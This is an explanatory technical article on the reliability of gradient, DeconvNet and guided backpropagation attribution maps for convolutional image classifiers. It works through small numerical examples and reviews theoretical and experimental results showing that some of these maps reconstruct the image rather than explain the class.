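# Reliability of gradient and deconvolution explanations for convolutional image classifiers

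## How gradient and deconvolution maps are computed

A pixel attribution map is an array the size of an image that gives each pixel a score for its contribution to one output of a neural network. Researchers and engineers use these maps to explain image classifiers. If a network labels a photograph "tabby cat", the map should mark the pixels that account for the label. Three early methods from 2013 and 2014 run the network backwards from an output to the pixels: the gradient map (also called saliency map or vanilla gradient), DeconvNet, and guided backpropagation.

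Gradient and deconvolution maps look quite different, even for the same network and photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, describe gradient maps as very noisy, and DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps as readable. A backward pass multiplies and adds the network's filter weights, so every map, including the clearer ones, contains traces of the filters. A viewer cannot tell at a glance which marks come from evidence in the photograph and which come from the filters. One can calculate these traces by hand for a very small network.

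### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The layers between the image and the logits mostly repeat the same few operations.

A convolutional layer has a set of kernels (or filters), small grids of weights that slide over the layer's input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Each kernel's sums form a new grid called a feature map. The stride is how many positions the kernel moves at each step. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that a stride of two gives the same result as moving the kernel one position at a time and keeping every other output. A ReLU then leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative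 numbers to zero. A unit is active if its output is above zero. Many networks then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window.

Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. Its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is therefore small in the first layer and grows with depth. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied a network that takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, applies 96 kernels of 7 by 7 pixels at stride 2, and pools the results over 3 by 3 windows. Four more convolutional layers follow. The last one passes 9,216 numbers (256 feature maps of 6 by 6) to fully connected layers, which produce the class scores. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every number in the layer below.

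### The backward pass

The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when the pixel's value increases slightly. Backpropagation computes this derivative for all pixels in one backward pass. It starts with a signal of 1 at the chosen logit and 0 at every other logit, then passes the signal down one layer at a time. R denotes the signal that reaches a unit from the layer above.

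Dumoulin and Visin write convolution as multiplication by a matrix. A 3 by 3 kernel has four positions on a 4 by 4 image, so the matrix has four rows of 16 entries, each with the nine kernel weights and seven zeros. The forward pass multiplies the image by this matrix. The backward pass multiplies the four incoming signals by the transposed matrix, which gives one number for each of the 16 pixels. This operation is called a transposed convolution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it more visually, as multiplying the whole kernel by each incoming number, placing each scaled copy where the kernel sat, and adding up the copies. At some strides the copies overlap unevenly, so some pixels receive more of them than their neighbours do.

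Transposed convolution is also commonly called "deconvolution". Dumoulin and Visin advise against this name because in mathematics a deconvolution is the inverse of a convolution, while a transposed convolution restores the input's shape but not necessarily its values. The name has probably misled some readers into thinking that DeconvNet undoes the network's computation.

The methods approximately reverse max-pooling by sending the signal to the position that held the largest activation and setting the rest of the window to zero. They differ in how they handle the ReLU. Let y be the input to the ReLU in the forward pass.

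- The gradient map keeps R where y is positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere.
- DeconvNet keeps R where R itself is positive, whatever y was.
- Guided backpropagation keeps R only where y and R are both positive.

Nie and colleagues express all three methods in one formula, T = h(R) · g′(y), where T is the signal that leaves the ReLU in the backward pass and g′ is the derivative of g. For the gradient map, h leaves R unchanged and g is the ReLU. For DeconvNet, h is the ReLU and g leaves y unchanged, so g′ is always 1. For guided backpropagation, both h and g are the ReLU.

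Only the gradient rule follows the chain rule. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who invented guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, acknowledge that it and DeconvNet compute an "imputed" version of the gradient rather than the true one. A pixel's score in either method's map is therefore generally not the rate at which the logit changes with that pixel.

Written explanations of these rules are sometimes imprecise. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes DeconvNet as remembering which activations the forward pass set to zero, although the formula beside this description correctly uses R alone. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that in its own variant of guided backpropagation, a pixel stands out only if some path from it to the output has only active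 units and positive derivatives. The standard rule is looser because it checks the sign of the total signal at each unit, and a positive total can include negative parts.

### A worked example

Suppose the image is a single row of four pixels with values (3, 1, 2, 0). The network has one kernel, (1, −1), which fits in three positions at stride 1. At each position, it subtracts the right pixel from the left one, which makes it a crude edge detector. The three pre-activations are 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 2). The network then multiplies these by the readout weights (1, 1, −1) and adds the results to get the logit, 2 + 0 − 2 = 0.

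In the backward pass, the signals that reach the three ReLUs are the readout weights, (1, 1, −1). Each method then removes some of these signals and places a copy of the kernel in the map for each one that remains.

| Method | Signals kept | Kernel copies added up | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
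| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |

A small change to the image shows which map tracks the logit. Raising the last pixel from 0 to 0.1 lowers the third pre-activation to 1.9, and because that unit's readout weight is negative, the logit rises to 0.1. The gradient map has the correct rate of change, 1, at that pixel. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both have 0 there because they discard the negative signal. DeconvNet also adds a copy of the filter for the middle unit, which was inactive and contributed nothing to the logit. That copy cancels the −1 at the second pixel and puts a −1 at the third.

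All three maps are sums of copies of the kernel (1, −1). The kernel's weights add up to zero, so the scores in each map also add up to zero, whichever class is chosen. Nie and colleagues prove more generally that, in a network with one convolutional layer and many kernels, each of the three maps is a weighted sum of kernel copies, one for every kernel at every position, and the methods differ only in which copies they drop. In a deeper network, the last step down to the pixels has the same form. The copies are still first-layer kernels, but their weights come from all the layers above.

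### What the inventors said the maps show

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what the units in the middle of a network respond to. To examine one activation, they set every other activation in its layer to zero and then repeated three steps until they reached the pixels: unpool, rectify, and filter with the transposed kernels. For unpooling, they used "switches", which are records of where each maximum was during the forward pass. They rectified because activations after a ReLU are never negative, and they wanted the reconstructed activations to be non-negative as well.

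Zeiler and Fergus described the result as resembling a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. They added that the projections implicitly show which parts of the image are discriminative, since the network had learned to discriminate between classes. In one case, the image patches that most excited a feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus were making a claim about single units in feature maps. Later authors who start the same backward pass from a class logit use DeconvNet for a different purpose.

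In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a given class. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Their map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three channels. The pixels with high values are those that need to change least to affect the score most, and the authors write that "one can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location".

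They supported this expectation with an entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a program has to draw a box around the object. They built a colour model of the object from pixels in the top 5% of the map and one of the background from pixels in the bottom 30%, then used a standard segmentation algorithm to separate the two. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which unlike their network had learned from location labels. The maps therefore carry some information about where objects are, but it is hard to tell how much from this result, because the colour segmentation filled in what the map missed. Simonyan and colleagues used segmentation because a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object.

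In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues compared gradients with DeconvNet. In a convolutional layer, both methods convolve the signal with the flipped kernel. In a max-pooling layer, the derivative goes to the position of the maximum, which is the position a DeconvNet switch records. The methods differ only at the ReLU, where DeconvNet tests the sign of R and the gradient tests the sign of y. Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient-based visualisation generalises DeconvNet, because it works for a unit in any layer, including fully connected ones. This is a fair reading of the algebra, but the difference at the ReLU turned out to matter a great deal.

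Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation after finding that DeconvNet did not produce recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. Guided backpropagation applies both sign tests at once. They argued that dropping negative signals removes the influence of neurons that lower the activation under study, and that the pattern of active ReLUs stands in for the missing switches. To compare the methods on equal terms, they replaced the strides in the trained network with 2 by 2 max-pooling, which gave DeconvNet the switches it needed. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures than DeconvNet both in this network and in a control network that had used max-pooling from the start.

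They claimed "sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions", and the pictures are sharper. But they judged the pictures by eye and did not compare maps for different classes, so the experiment cannot show whether the classification depends on the sharp regions. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) made a similar unsupported inference in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compared the methods on two photographs and credited guided backpropagation with the sharpest view of the features important for the classification.

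### Sensitivity and contribution

Even a perfectly computed gradient measures only local sensitivity, the effect of a tiny change to a pixel on the output. Most people who ask why a network chose a class want to know more than that. Sensitivity also differs from contribution, which is how much of the output is due to a pixel having its actual value rather than a baseline value such as zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if someone has put $100,000 into the low-yield investment and $1,000 into the high-yield one, these contribute $105,000 and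 $10,000, so the low-yield investment contributes more despite its smaller derivative. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units also differ, since a sensitivity is expressed in units of output per unit of input and a contribution in units of output.

Gradient times input, the simplest attempt to measure contribution, multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. In the worked example it gives (3, −1, −2, 0), which adds up to the logit of 0. The last pixel gets 0 because its value is zero, even though the logit is as sensitive to it as to any other pixel. The method only approximates contribution. Setting the third pixel to zero activates the middle unit and raises the logit from 0 to 3, so by that measure the pixel contributes −3, not −2.

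Multiplying by the input also brings the image into the map. Ancona and colleagues remark that this often makes maps sharper, and that nobody knows how much of the sharpness comes from the original image. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, any method that satisfies a common set of axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder. It suggests that these methods may also share gradient times input's tendency to act like an edge detector.

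A gradient can also miss a contribution entirely. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the change in x caused the entire change in the output. According to the paper, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation have the same defect.

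How much gradient scores differ from gradient-times-input scores depends on the network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, using a small network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables with known equations. The correlation between gradient scores and those from gradient times input and related methods was between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised it to at most 0.35. Three weather-like variables differ greatly from a photograph, so the figures may not carry over to image classifiers, but they show that one kind of score cannot be assumed to approximate the other.

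Gradients also fluctuate with very small changes to the image. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, typically 50, and averages their maps to reduce these fluctuations.

### Object evidence and filter-level patterns

A mark in a map might reflect object evidence or belong to a filter-level pattern. Object evidence is image content that the network uses to tell the chosen class from the others. It can lie outside the object. If the logit for "dog" depends on the grass around the dog, the grass is object evidence. A filter-level pattern is structure in a map that comes from the kernels, the stride or the pooling, and would appear regardless of which class is being explained.

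Explaining a different class with the same image and network shows how the methods differ. In the worked example, add a second class with readout weights (1, 1, −5), so that the third unit counts five times as heavily against it as against the original class. Its logit is −8, compared with 0 for the original class. The gradient map becomes (1, −1, −5, 5), but the DeconvNet and guided maps do not change, because the only difference between the classes is a negative weight and both methods discard negative signals. The gradient map still consists of pairs of equal and opposite scores. This pairing is the filter-level pattern, while the size of the scores in each pair depends on the class.

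The modified rules do not always make a map insensitive to the class. For a class with readout weights (−1, 1, 1), the guided map changes to (0, 0, 1, −1), at the other end of the row. Real networks have far more kernels and layers, so their sensitivity to the class has to be tested by experiment. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reported nearly identical guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph that contained both animals. Nie and colleagues found the same insensitivity and attributed it to partial recovery of the input image. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Grad-CAM as an alternative. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, weights each feature map there by its average gradient for the class, and adds the weighted maps into a coarse map of the positive evidence.

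This kind of comparison works much better with a cat and a dog at opposite ends of a photograph than with two breeds of cat. The two breeds may share most of their evidence, in which case a faithful map should look similar for both. If the map does not change between the cat and the dog, it is hard to defend as object evidence. A change does not show that the map is faithful, however, since noise that depends on the readout weights would change too.

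## Theory: when the backward pass reconstructs the image

In the four-pixel example, the guided map was the same for two classes that differed only in a negative weight. Nie and colleagues argue that this is normal in large networks. They say guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image whichever class is being explained, and so does DeconvNet if the network has max-pooling. They prove this for guided backpropagation in an untrained network and extend it to trained networks with weaker arguments and experiments.

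### A network with random weights

The network in the proof has three layers: the image, a convolutional layer followed by a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. The convolutional layer has N filters with p weights each; for a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image, p = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The layer applies each filter to J patches of the image, and the pixel values of patch j form a vector y_j of p numbers. Nie and colleagues draw every weight in both layers independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c, so the network has learned nothing that a map could show.

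Let w_i be the weights of filter i, and V_ij,k the readout weight that connects this filter at patch j to logit k. All three maps then have the form

map_k = (1/Z) · Σ_j D_jᵀ Σ_i h(V_ij,k) · w̃_ij

The inner sum adds the filter copies at one patch. D_jᵀ places the result at the patch's position in the image, the outer sum adds the overlapping patches, and Z rescales the total. As before, h leaves the readout weight unchanged for the gradient map and sets negative weights to zero for DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. The filter copy w̃_ij always equals w_i in DeconvNet, but in the gradient map and guided backpropagation it is zero wherever the filter is inactive and w_i elsewhere.

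If N is large, the inner sum is close to N times the average of its terms. The readout weights and the filters are independent, so this average is the average of h(V) multiplied by the average filter copy. The product is zero for two of the methods. (The factor 0.4 is 1/√(2π).)

| Method | Average of h(V) | Average filter copy at a patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0 | 0.4c in the direction of the patch | noise |
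| DeconvNet | 0.4c | 0 | noise |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.4c | 0.4c in the direction of the patch | image |

Random filters point in all directions equally often, so they average to zero. But the active filters all point to the same side as the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, which leaves a vector in the patch's direction. This recovers the patch's pattern even though no single filter contains it. For a two-pixel patch with direction (0.6, 0.8) and c = 1, the average copy is about (0.24, 0.32).

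The gradient uses only active filters, but it multiplies them by readout weights that are negative as often as positive, so the copies of the image cancel. They also cancel in DeconvNet, which has positive readout weights but includes the inactive filters. Both methods therefore produce approximately Gaussian noise. Guided backpropagation avoids both cancellations because it combines active filters with positive readout weights. The class enters the formula only through these weights, and averaging over many of them removes its effect.

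The ideal guided map would reproduce every patch with the same strength, however faint it was in the photograph, because the average depends only on the patch's direction. Nie and colleagues obtain the image itself by assuming that all patches have the same norm (length as a vector). Patches in a real photograph have different norms, so the map would exaggerate the faint ones.

Three years earlier, *Why are deep nets reversible* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2015) showed a related result for layers whose weights behave like random numbers. Multiplying a sparse set of hidden activations by the transposed weights creates an input that, when run forwards, produces nearly the same activations. This also works for untrained networks. Reconstruction by guided backpropagation is more surprising, because its backward pass starts from a logit and does not carry the activations down. In the three-layer network,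 the backward pass gets all its information about the image from the record of which filters were active.

Nie and colleagues checked the theorems on a photograph of a tabby cat, using 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels at stride 2. Only the guided map was recognisable. When they replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected one of 4,096 units, all three maps were noise.

### How filter size affects the recovery

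Those two networks differ in the number of weights per filter. An average of N random vectors with p entries typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to √(p/N), so getting the error below ε requires roughly p/ε² filters.

| Kernel on a colour image | p | p/ε² for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 14,700 |
| 11 × 11 | 363 | 36,300 |

This is an upper bound, so fewer filters may be enough, and the formula omits constant and logarithmic factors. The ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers. Compared with a 3 by 3 kernel, a 7 by 7 kernel needs about 5.4 times as many filters and an 11 by 11 kernel about 13.4 times as many.

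The hidden factors can be large. Nie and colleagues take the bound from *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2017). It depends on p through the sum of the variances of the vector's entries, and another term depends on the desired confidence. The paper's main theorem covers a special estimator for data with extreme outliers and has constants as large as 400. With those constants, it would require hundreds of millions of 3 by 3 filters. But the backward pass computes a plain sum, and Gaussian weights have no extreme outliers, so an older and much tighter bound that Lugosi and Mendelson quote applies instead.

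With c = 1 and 2,700 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the typical error, calculated directly, is about 0.07. The mean vector has a length of 0.4, so the error is 18% of the signal. The bound covers only the average of the filter copies. Including the random readout weights raises the error to about 31%.

Ordinary first layers have far fewer filters than this (the network of Zeiler and Fergus has 96), yet guided backpropagation maps are readable. This is partly because the bound applies to a single patch, and a typical pixel lies in several patches (about 12 for a 7 by 7 kernel at stride 2) whose errors partly cancel.

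A further experiment shows that the bound is only a rough guide. Nie and colleagues shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network and increased its hidden layer to 70,000 units. The guided map still looked worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The bound alone would give the opposite order, since p/N is about 0.18 for the fully connected network and 2.3 for the convolutional one. Nie and colleagues conclude that local connections make guided maps readable. This is plausible, but the convolutional network also had overlapping patches and a larger image, in which the eye can average out more of the noise.

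### Max-pooling and depth

DeconvNet gives noise in the three-layer network because it ignores which filters were active. Adding a max-pooling layer after the ReLU supplies most of that information. Signals then return only to the unit with the largest value in each pooling window, which was active if any unit in the window was. Most of the filter copies that reach the map therefore belong to active filters, and they average to the patch instead of zero. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the gradient and guided maps behaved as before.

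DeconvNet matches guided backpropagation only approximately. When a window contains no active unit, pooling still picks a position, and DeconvNet adds a copy of a filter that points away from the patch. Pooling also drops all but one of the active units in a window. If each unit is active with probability one half, independently of its neighbours, the winner in a 2 by 2 window is inactive one time in 16, and slightly fewer than half of the active units win. In practice neighbouring patches overlap, so their units tend to be active or inactive together, and windows without an active unit are more common. Adding filters shrinks the error of guided backpropagation but does not remove these errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the texture-like marks in DeconvNet maps. Strides can also leave regular patterns.

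For deeper random networks, they argue that the signals reaching the first layer still behave like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so the same analysis applies. The proof treats each weight as independent of whether its unit is active, since one weight among many hardly affects whether the unit is active. This step is doubtful for guided backpropagation, because the image recovery in the three-layer network comes from this slight dependence, added up over many filters. The conclusion still fits the experiment. In VGG-16, a standard classifier with 16 layers of weights, random weights gave guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps that reproduced the fine details of the photograph.

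### Trained networks

Trained filters no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and is missing from the map. Nie and colleagues call the set of such patches a "dead zone". Higher layers remove more patches, including much of the background. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour. The two look similar, but the guided maps leave out some background that the edge detector marks.

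A guided map looks like an explanation because this selection keeps the object and removes the background. Nie and colleagues argue that the selection does not depend on the class, so the map does not explain the classification. They picked two units at random in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were very similar. They infer from this that the backward pass gives nearly the same map, F(x), from every unit in that layer. The map for any class k is then a positive mixture of these maps, so after rescaling it is nearly F(x), which does not depend on k.

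The inference from the histograms is weak, because shuffling a unit's weights leaves the histogram unchanged but makes the unit respond to different features. The claim about trained networks therefore depends on the experiments.

In one of these, Nie and colleagues computed maps of the tabby photograph for the highest logit of a trained VGG-16 and for several random ones. The gradient map changed greatly from logit to logit, while the DeconvNet and guided maps stayed almost the same. They then took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two random logits for each, and measured the Euclidean distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other methods, in both a trained and a random VGG-16.

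In the random network, the gradient map is only noise that changes with the logit, so the large distance there is not evidence that the gradient is a reliable explanation.

The same caution applies to a test with an adversarial image, a photograph altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. When the alteration changed the prediction from "panda" to "busby" (a military fur hat), the gradient map changed visibly, while the guided and DeconvNet maps hardly did. Nie and colleagues take the change in the gradient map as confirmation that it highlights the important pixels, but the experiment shows only that the map is sensitive.

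A last experiment shows where in the network the selection happens. VGG-16 was given its trained weights up to a certain layer, and the later layers were left random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the guided map. From the last group of convolutional layers onwards, training made almost no difference, even in the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores. When only a single layer was randomised, the damage was greatest if it was the first layer, in which case the whole map blurred.

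### Chains of non-negative matrices

Some related methods lose information about the class for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of a logit and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. One version, LRP-α1β0, counts only positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop use the same rule, known as the z⁺-rule.

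Under this rule, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. The backward pass therefore produces the same map, apart from its scale, whatever signal it starts from.

In a small example of the effect, each layer in a chain applies the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6) to the signal. The signal starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

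| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two signals to 30% of what it was. If we change the entry 0.4 to −0.4, the signals after four layers are about (−0.07, 0.24) and (−0.32, −0.15), which are still 99 degrees apart. Without negative entries, each layer can only form positive mixtures of the columns it receives. These mixtures stay inside the cone those columns span, and the cone narrows with every layer.

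The theorem excludes some cases, such as matrices that approach a limit with two orthogonal columns. The identity matrix, for instance, passes every signal on unchanged. Convolutions with 1 by 1 kernels do not mix locations, so the signals converge separately at each location and the upper layers can still make one region brighter than another. Where the theorem applies, convergence can be fast. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, and after seven multiplications the columns were identical up to rounding error.

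Measurements on trained networks agree with the theorem. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 ImageNet images, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

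The theorem covers LRP-α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop. It does not cover the gradient, whose matrices have entries of both signs, or guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. These last two methods apply a ReLU to the backward signal itself, so a layer no longer acts as a fixed matrix. Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for this different failure, but they also found in their own measurements that both methods became nearly independent of the starting signal.

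DeepLIFT, which explains the change in a logit relative to a reference image, did not converge. Its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the negative values carry the information about the class.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one account of guided backpropagation, LRP-α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad, a method that drops all but the strongest contributions at each ReLU. They group these methods under a "negative filtering rule". A rule belongs to this group if it removes terms from the gradient's backward pass and thereby increases the inner product between the outgoing signal and the activations of the layer below. (An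 inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.)

This holds for guided backpropagation because it drops the negative signals, which are the only ones that reduce the inner product. The inner product equals the sum, over the units of the layer above, of each unit's activation times the signal that reaches it, and activations are never negative. In the four-pixel example, the active units both had activation 2 and received the signals 1 and −1. The inner product with the image is therefore 2 − 2 = 0 for the gradient map and 2 for the guided map.

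Zheng and colleagues measure alignment as the cosine of the angle between the map and the image, which is 1 if the map is a rescaled copy of the image. In the example, the cosine is 0 for the gradient map and 0.38 for the guided map. They prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any negative filtering rule approximately returns the image. The weights can have any distribution, Gaussian or not, that has mean zero and is isotropic, meaning that no direction is more likely than another.

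To test this, Zheng and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights from three distributions. Weights drawn from a ring, which is isotropic but not Gaussian, aligned the maps with the image about as well as Gaussian weights did. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are not isotropic, did worse and distorted the colours. Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights for their proof and made no claim about other distributions, so Zheng and colleagues go too far when they present this as a case where the earlier theory predicts the wrong result. The experiment does suggest that isotropy is what matters.

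They also treat deeper networks more carefully. Once the upper layers have aligned the backward signal with the activations, the two are no longer independent, so they cannot simply repeat the one-layer proof. They show instead that if the filters in a layer are orthogonal and equally long, a signal proportional to the activations leads to a map at least as well aligned as one from independent random signals. Alignment in one layer then helps alignment in the next, an effect they call "cascade alignment". When they replaced the gradient rule with a modified rule layer by layer from the top, alignment with the image increased, but less so in the trained VGG-16, whose filters are less orthogonal and vary more in length.

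So far this agrees with the view that the maps reconstruct the image, but Zheng and colleagues interpret the reconstruction more favourably. In their view, the maps show the input information that the network uses for its decision, rather than pixel scores. In a trained network, the edges of the object remain because they activate units in the higher layers, while the background fades because it does not.

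### Explaining one class against another

This interpretation has some merit, because if the early layers do not respond to a stretch of lake, later layers cannot use it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They also report that guided backpropagation does better than the gradient in tests that blur the pixels each method ranks highest. A guided map can therefore indicate which parts of an image get through the network's filters.

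It doesn't fully record even that, because it leaves out content whose only effect is to lower the logit, such as the edge between the last two pixels of the four-pixel example. The network may therefore have used an area that appears blank.

The larger difficulty is that a network can use information that does not favour the class in question. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals activate higher layers, so a map of the information used would show both animals whether the class is "cat" or "dog". The map would be accurate but would not explain why one logit is higher than the other.

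Zheng and colleagues did not test this, since they never compared maps for two classes of the same image. One of their results counts against the favourable reading. They started the backward pass from the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from the weakest 10% of the positive ones. In the higher layers, both gave the same map. Such a map cannot show which high-level features were strongly present, and a comparison between classes depends on that.

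In another experiment, they feed the guided map back into the network as if it were an image and score how closely the contributions to the class output match those from the original photograph, with 1 as a perfect match. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, higher scores were associated with more accurate predictions. This shows that the maps retain content the network can use. But the original photograph, submitted as its own map, would score 1, so the score rewards reconstruction and cannot be used to distinguish it from explanation.

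*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) reproduces a contrastive explanation method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. The method compares classes by taking the map for one class and subtracting a weighted average of the maps for all other classes, with more weight on the more likely ones. For many gradient-based methods, this amounts to starting the backward pass from the class's softmax probability instead of its logit.

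They tested it on a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, using photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two species looked much alike, even for Grad-CAM, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. They then kept only the regions that favoured the second species and blurred the rest. With ordinary Grad-CAM maps, the second species' share of the pair's combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46. With contrastive maps it rose to 0.76, which shows that the regions they highlighted help distinguish the two species.

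Eriksson and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, but the algebra suggests that subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' maps would probably not help much. If every class has the same map F(x), the subtraction leaves F(x) − F(x) = 0. Whatever is left in practice comes from the small differences between the maps. Starting from the softmax probability is not equivalent to this subtraction for guided backpropagation, because its backward pass does not treat positive and negative signals alike.

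*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) suggests how much those negative signals matter in trained networks. Shu projected the channels (feature maps) of the last convolutional stage back to the pixels, using a backward pass with small trained corrections for brightness and contrast. The projections mostly shared one pattern, the scene as a whole, which on average accounted for 77% of their energy (the sum of squared pixel values) in one combination of network and dataset and 96% in another.

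Shu then combined the channels with the classifier's weights for the predicted class. The positively weighted and negatively weighted channels each showed both object and background. The shared scene largely cancelled, and the object stood out, only when the two groups were added together. The effect appeared in four convolutional networks but not in a vision transformer, which lacks convolutional layers of this kind. A focus on the object is also not, by itself, evidence for one class over another. Where the classifier directly follows a ReLU layer, guided backpropagation removes the negatively weighted channels at its first step, so this cancellation cannot occur.

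## Kernel size, stride and pooling as sources of visible patterns

The pattern that kernel copies leave in a map depends on their spacing as well as their weights. If a stride above one makes the copies overlap unevenly, the map can show a regular grid unrelated to the photograph.

### Counting the copies

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain that a transposed convolution covers the pixels unevenly if the stride does not divide the kernel size. They focus mainly on networks that generate images, where uneven coverage leaves a fine checkerboard in the picture. But the backward pass through a strided convolution is the same operation, so it can leave the same pattern in a gradient.

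In a row of pixels numbered from 0, copies of a size-3 kernel at stride 2 start at pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on. Pixel 4 lies in the copy that starts at 2 and the one that starts at 4, while pixel 5 lies only in the second. Away from the border, the number of copies covering a pixel alternates between 2 and 1. In a two-dimensional image, a pixel's count is its row count times its column count, which gives 4, 2 or 1.

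| Kernel | Stride | Copies per pixel along a row | Copies per pixel in the image | Highest count divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 or 1 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 | 2 | 4, 3 | 16, 12 or 9 | 1.8 |
| 11 × 11 | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 9, 6 or 4 | 2.25 |
| 1 × 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 or 0 | undefined |

At a fixed stride, a larger kernel makes the remaining unevenness smaller, because one copy more or less matters less among many.

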